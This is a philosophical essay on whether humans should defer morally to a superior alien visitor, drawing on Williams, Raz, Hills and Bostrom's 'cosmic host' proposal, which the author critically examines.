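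The American philosopher Cora Diamond argues in *Bernard Williams on the Human Prejudice* (2018) that Singer and McMahan misunderstood Williams's essay, which she connects with his wider criticism of moral theory. In an earlier paper, she pointed out that we don't eat our dead. A corpse can't think or suffer, so its abilities don't explain our restraint, and the fact that it was a human being seems to matter in itself. McMahan has replied to this kind of example by asking whether the practice refutes the theory or the reverse.

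Grau also defends Williams against the charge that species is an arbitrary matter of genes. Savulescu argued that species doesn't matter to us, because if we discovered that half of our neighbours were made of silicon, we would probably treat them as before. Grau answers that we would still count them as human in the everyday sense of the word, which people used long before anyone knew about genes. This is a good defence, but it makes human loyalty more flexible than Williams's question suggests. If people could accept silicon neighbours as their own, they might also accept aliens who had lived next door for three generations, and it would then be less clear who was on which side.

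### When to take its word on right and wrong

Suppose we have checked a thousand of the visitor's claims and all were true. If its other claims are of the same kind, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next one a 1 in 1,002 chance of being false. But claims about right and wrong may be different. The visitor's record on bridges and drugs comes from tests whose results everyone could see, and nobody has a comparable test for moral advice.

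Much moral advice depends on facts, though. If the visitor said that we should stop boiling lobsters because they suffer terribly, we could defer to it about whether lobsters suffer and rely on our own view that terrible suffering is bad. Deferring to it would be as reasonable here as in zoology. Deferring would be less reasonable if the visitor told us that breaking promises is harmless and couldn't explain why in terms we understood.

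Some philosophers find it odd to accept purely moral claims on trust. In an example from Alison Hills, Eleanor enjoys meat but gives it up because a reliable friend tells her that eating it is wrong. Her belief may be true, but she doesn't understand the reasons for it, so she can't apply them to new cases or explain them to others. Hills thinks this understanding is a large part of what we want from moral thinking. However, the animals Eleanor no longer eats are just as well off whether or not she understands. If a visitor with an excellent record told us that something we did was a terrible wrong, and we could stop with little sacrifice, it would be self-indulgent to carry on until we understood why.

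Advice to do something terrible is another matter. Suppose Ann thinks the odds are 99 to 1 that the visitor is a trustworthy moral adviser. She thinks that a trustworthy adviser would have one chance in a billion of recommending the removal of humanity, and an untrustworthy one a chance of one in a thousand. When the visitor recommends it, the formula for updating odds gives:

odds that it is trustworthy = 99 × (1/1,000,000,000) ÷ (1/1,000) ≈ 1 to 10,000

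Ann should conclude that the visitor has made a mistake or is lying, despite its excellent record. But this conclusion depends on how confident she was to begin with. A slave owner in 1750 who was equally sure that slavery was right could have used the same calculation to dismiss a visitor that told him to free his slaves. So Ann's calculation is only as good as her reasons for her initial confidence. She also has to consider whether people could undo a mistake. They could change their minds after freeing the slaves, but they couldn't reverse the removal of humanity.

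Even a being that always gave correct moral advice might have no right to enforce it. The philosopher David Estlund calls it a fallacy to infer that an expert should be the boss. The best case for that inference comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. In his view, an authority is normally legitimate if people would do better at acting on the reasons they already have by following its orders than by relying on their own judgement. A visitor could easily meet this condition for air traffic, and perhaps for preventing wars. But Raz made an exception for matters in which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly, such as whom to marry. The main dispute between humans and Williams's aliens would be about how much of their own future humans should decide for themselves, and the aliens' skill at administration wouldn't settle it.

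### Whether moral truth depends on us

In *Peter Singer — Moral Truths and Moral Secrets*, Singer explained to Walker one of the disagreements behind this question. Immanuel Kant, Henry Sidgwick and Derek Parfit believed that there are objective reasons for action, which apply to people whatever they want. Hume and his followers held that reasons must start from what people care about.

If moral truths are independent of us, the visitor might discover them as it discovers theorems, and we might be as ignorant of them as we are of its physics. This possibility is the strongest reason to defer to it. But the visitor might be good at mathematics and unable to recognize moral truths, or it might know what is right and not care, and we would have trouble telling. Objective moral truths might also be less impartial than the collaborators hope. Grau points out that objective reasons, if they exist,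 could include a reason for humans to care specially about humanity, just as they could include one for parents to care specially about their children.

An honest alien visitor's moral beliefs would help us check our own. *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism* (Singer and de Lazari-Radek, 2016) defends the view that reason supports impartial concern for everyone, and discusses whether evolution casts more doubt on selfishness than on universal benevolence. Natural selection would have made people feel that their own good matters most whether or not that was true. If a species with a completely separate history also believed in impartial concern, this would be some evidence that the belief isn't an accident of human evolution, though not conclusive evidence, because both species might have evolved under similar pressures to cooperate.

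Williams held that a person has a reason to do something only if she could decide to do it by reasoning soundly from what already motivates her, including her loyalties, emotions and projects. If he is right, the visitor can still correct us. It may know that we have our facts wrong, or foresee that we would care about something if we imagined it more vividly. But whether its advice was correct would depend on what motivates us. If it told us to give up our music and our families, and we could not reach that conclusion by reasoning from anything we care about, we would have no reason to do it. The visitor might still have excellent reasons of its own for wanting us to, without either side being mistaken.

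### Bostrom's cosmic host

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), Nick Bostrom suggests that we should show some deference to superior beings even before any arrive. He uses the term "cosmic host" for the beings whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale, which could be civilisations that span galaxies, artificial superintelligences, gods, or people running a simulation in which we live. He thinks that such a host probably exists, because it could exist in several independent ways. For example, an infinite universe would almost certainly contain extremely advanced civilisations.

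These beings may have norms, as clubs and countries do. Bostrom thinks we might have prudential reasons to respect them, because the host could reward or punish us, and he offers three possible moral reasons:

- The host's norms, or an idealised version of them, might be part of what morality is.
- We might owe the host ordinary consideration. Travellers who share a sleeping compartment should keep the window open if everyone else has asked for it, and guests should follow the rules of the house even if they find them odd.
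- If moral truths are independent of everyone, beings who know far more than we do about everything else have probably discovered more of them.

He concludes that humility is more appropriate than insisting that human values prevail at all costs. He applies this mainly to AI, arguing that any superintelligence humans build should become a "good cosmic citizen" that cooperates with the host. He also suggests, more tentatively, that the host might object to delays that greatly increased the chance that humans would never build one.

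*What can we say about the cosmic host* breaks the proposal down into five assumptions. Advanced civilisations must be rational in some recognisable sense, be able to coordinate, and have stable preferences about the cosmos. Some of these preferences must give us reasons to act, and a superintelligence must be able to find out what they are. If each assumption had a 70 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would be only about 17 per cent. The essay also notes that powerful civilisations might have no interest in us, might hide from one another, or might shut down for billions of years until a colder universe made computing more efficient.

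Bostrom's comparisons don't fit our situation very well. The other travellers feel the stuffy air and have asked for the window to stay open, whereas the host has asked us for nothing and may never feel any effect of what we do. A guest also knows who the host is, which we don't. An infinite universe might also contain powerful civilisations with opposite wishes, so that pleasing one would offend another. Bostrom allows that the host may be divided, but suggests that advanced civilisations might converge, because similar pressures shape them or because they predict one another's choices.

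Even people who accept the argument have to guess what the norms are. *What can we say about the cosmic host* proposes a minimal set that cooperative beings might share: keeping beliefs accurate, giving some weight to everyone's interests, preventing extreme suffering first, cooperating, and avoiding irreversible steps. Many humans already hold these principles without having heard of a cosmic host. The more specific a norm is, the less reason we have to think we have guessed it correctly.

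*God the Cosmic Host and AI Creation* (2024), which welcomes Bostrom's paper from a religious point of view, argues that it is incoherent to trust in a superhuman future for humanity while doubting that superhuman intelligence already exists. But a person can consistently expect superhuman intelligence in the future and doubt that it exists now. If humans are among the earliest civilisations, as Hanson and colleagues suspect, the first vastly superior beings within our reach may not exist yet.

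A visitor might also claim to speak for the host. In 1513 Spanish officials drew up the *Requerimiento*, a declaration for soldiers to read to the people of the Americas before attacking them. According to it, God had set the Pope over all nations, a pope had given these lands to Spain, and those who refused to submit would be to blame for their own deaths. Soldiers often read it out in Spanish to people who didn't know the language. Even if an alien announced its authority in perfect English, we would be no more able than those people were to check who had sent it.
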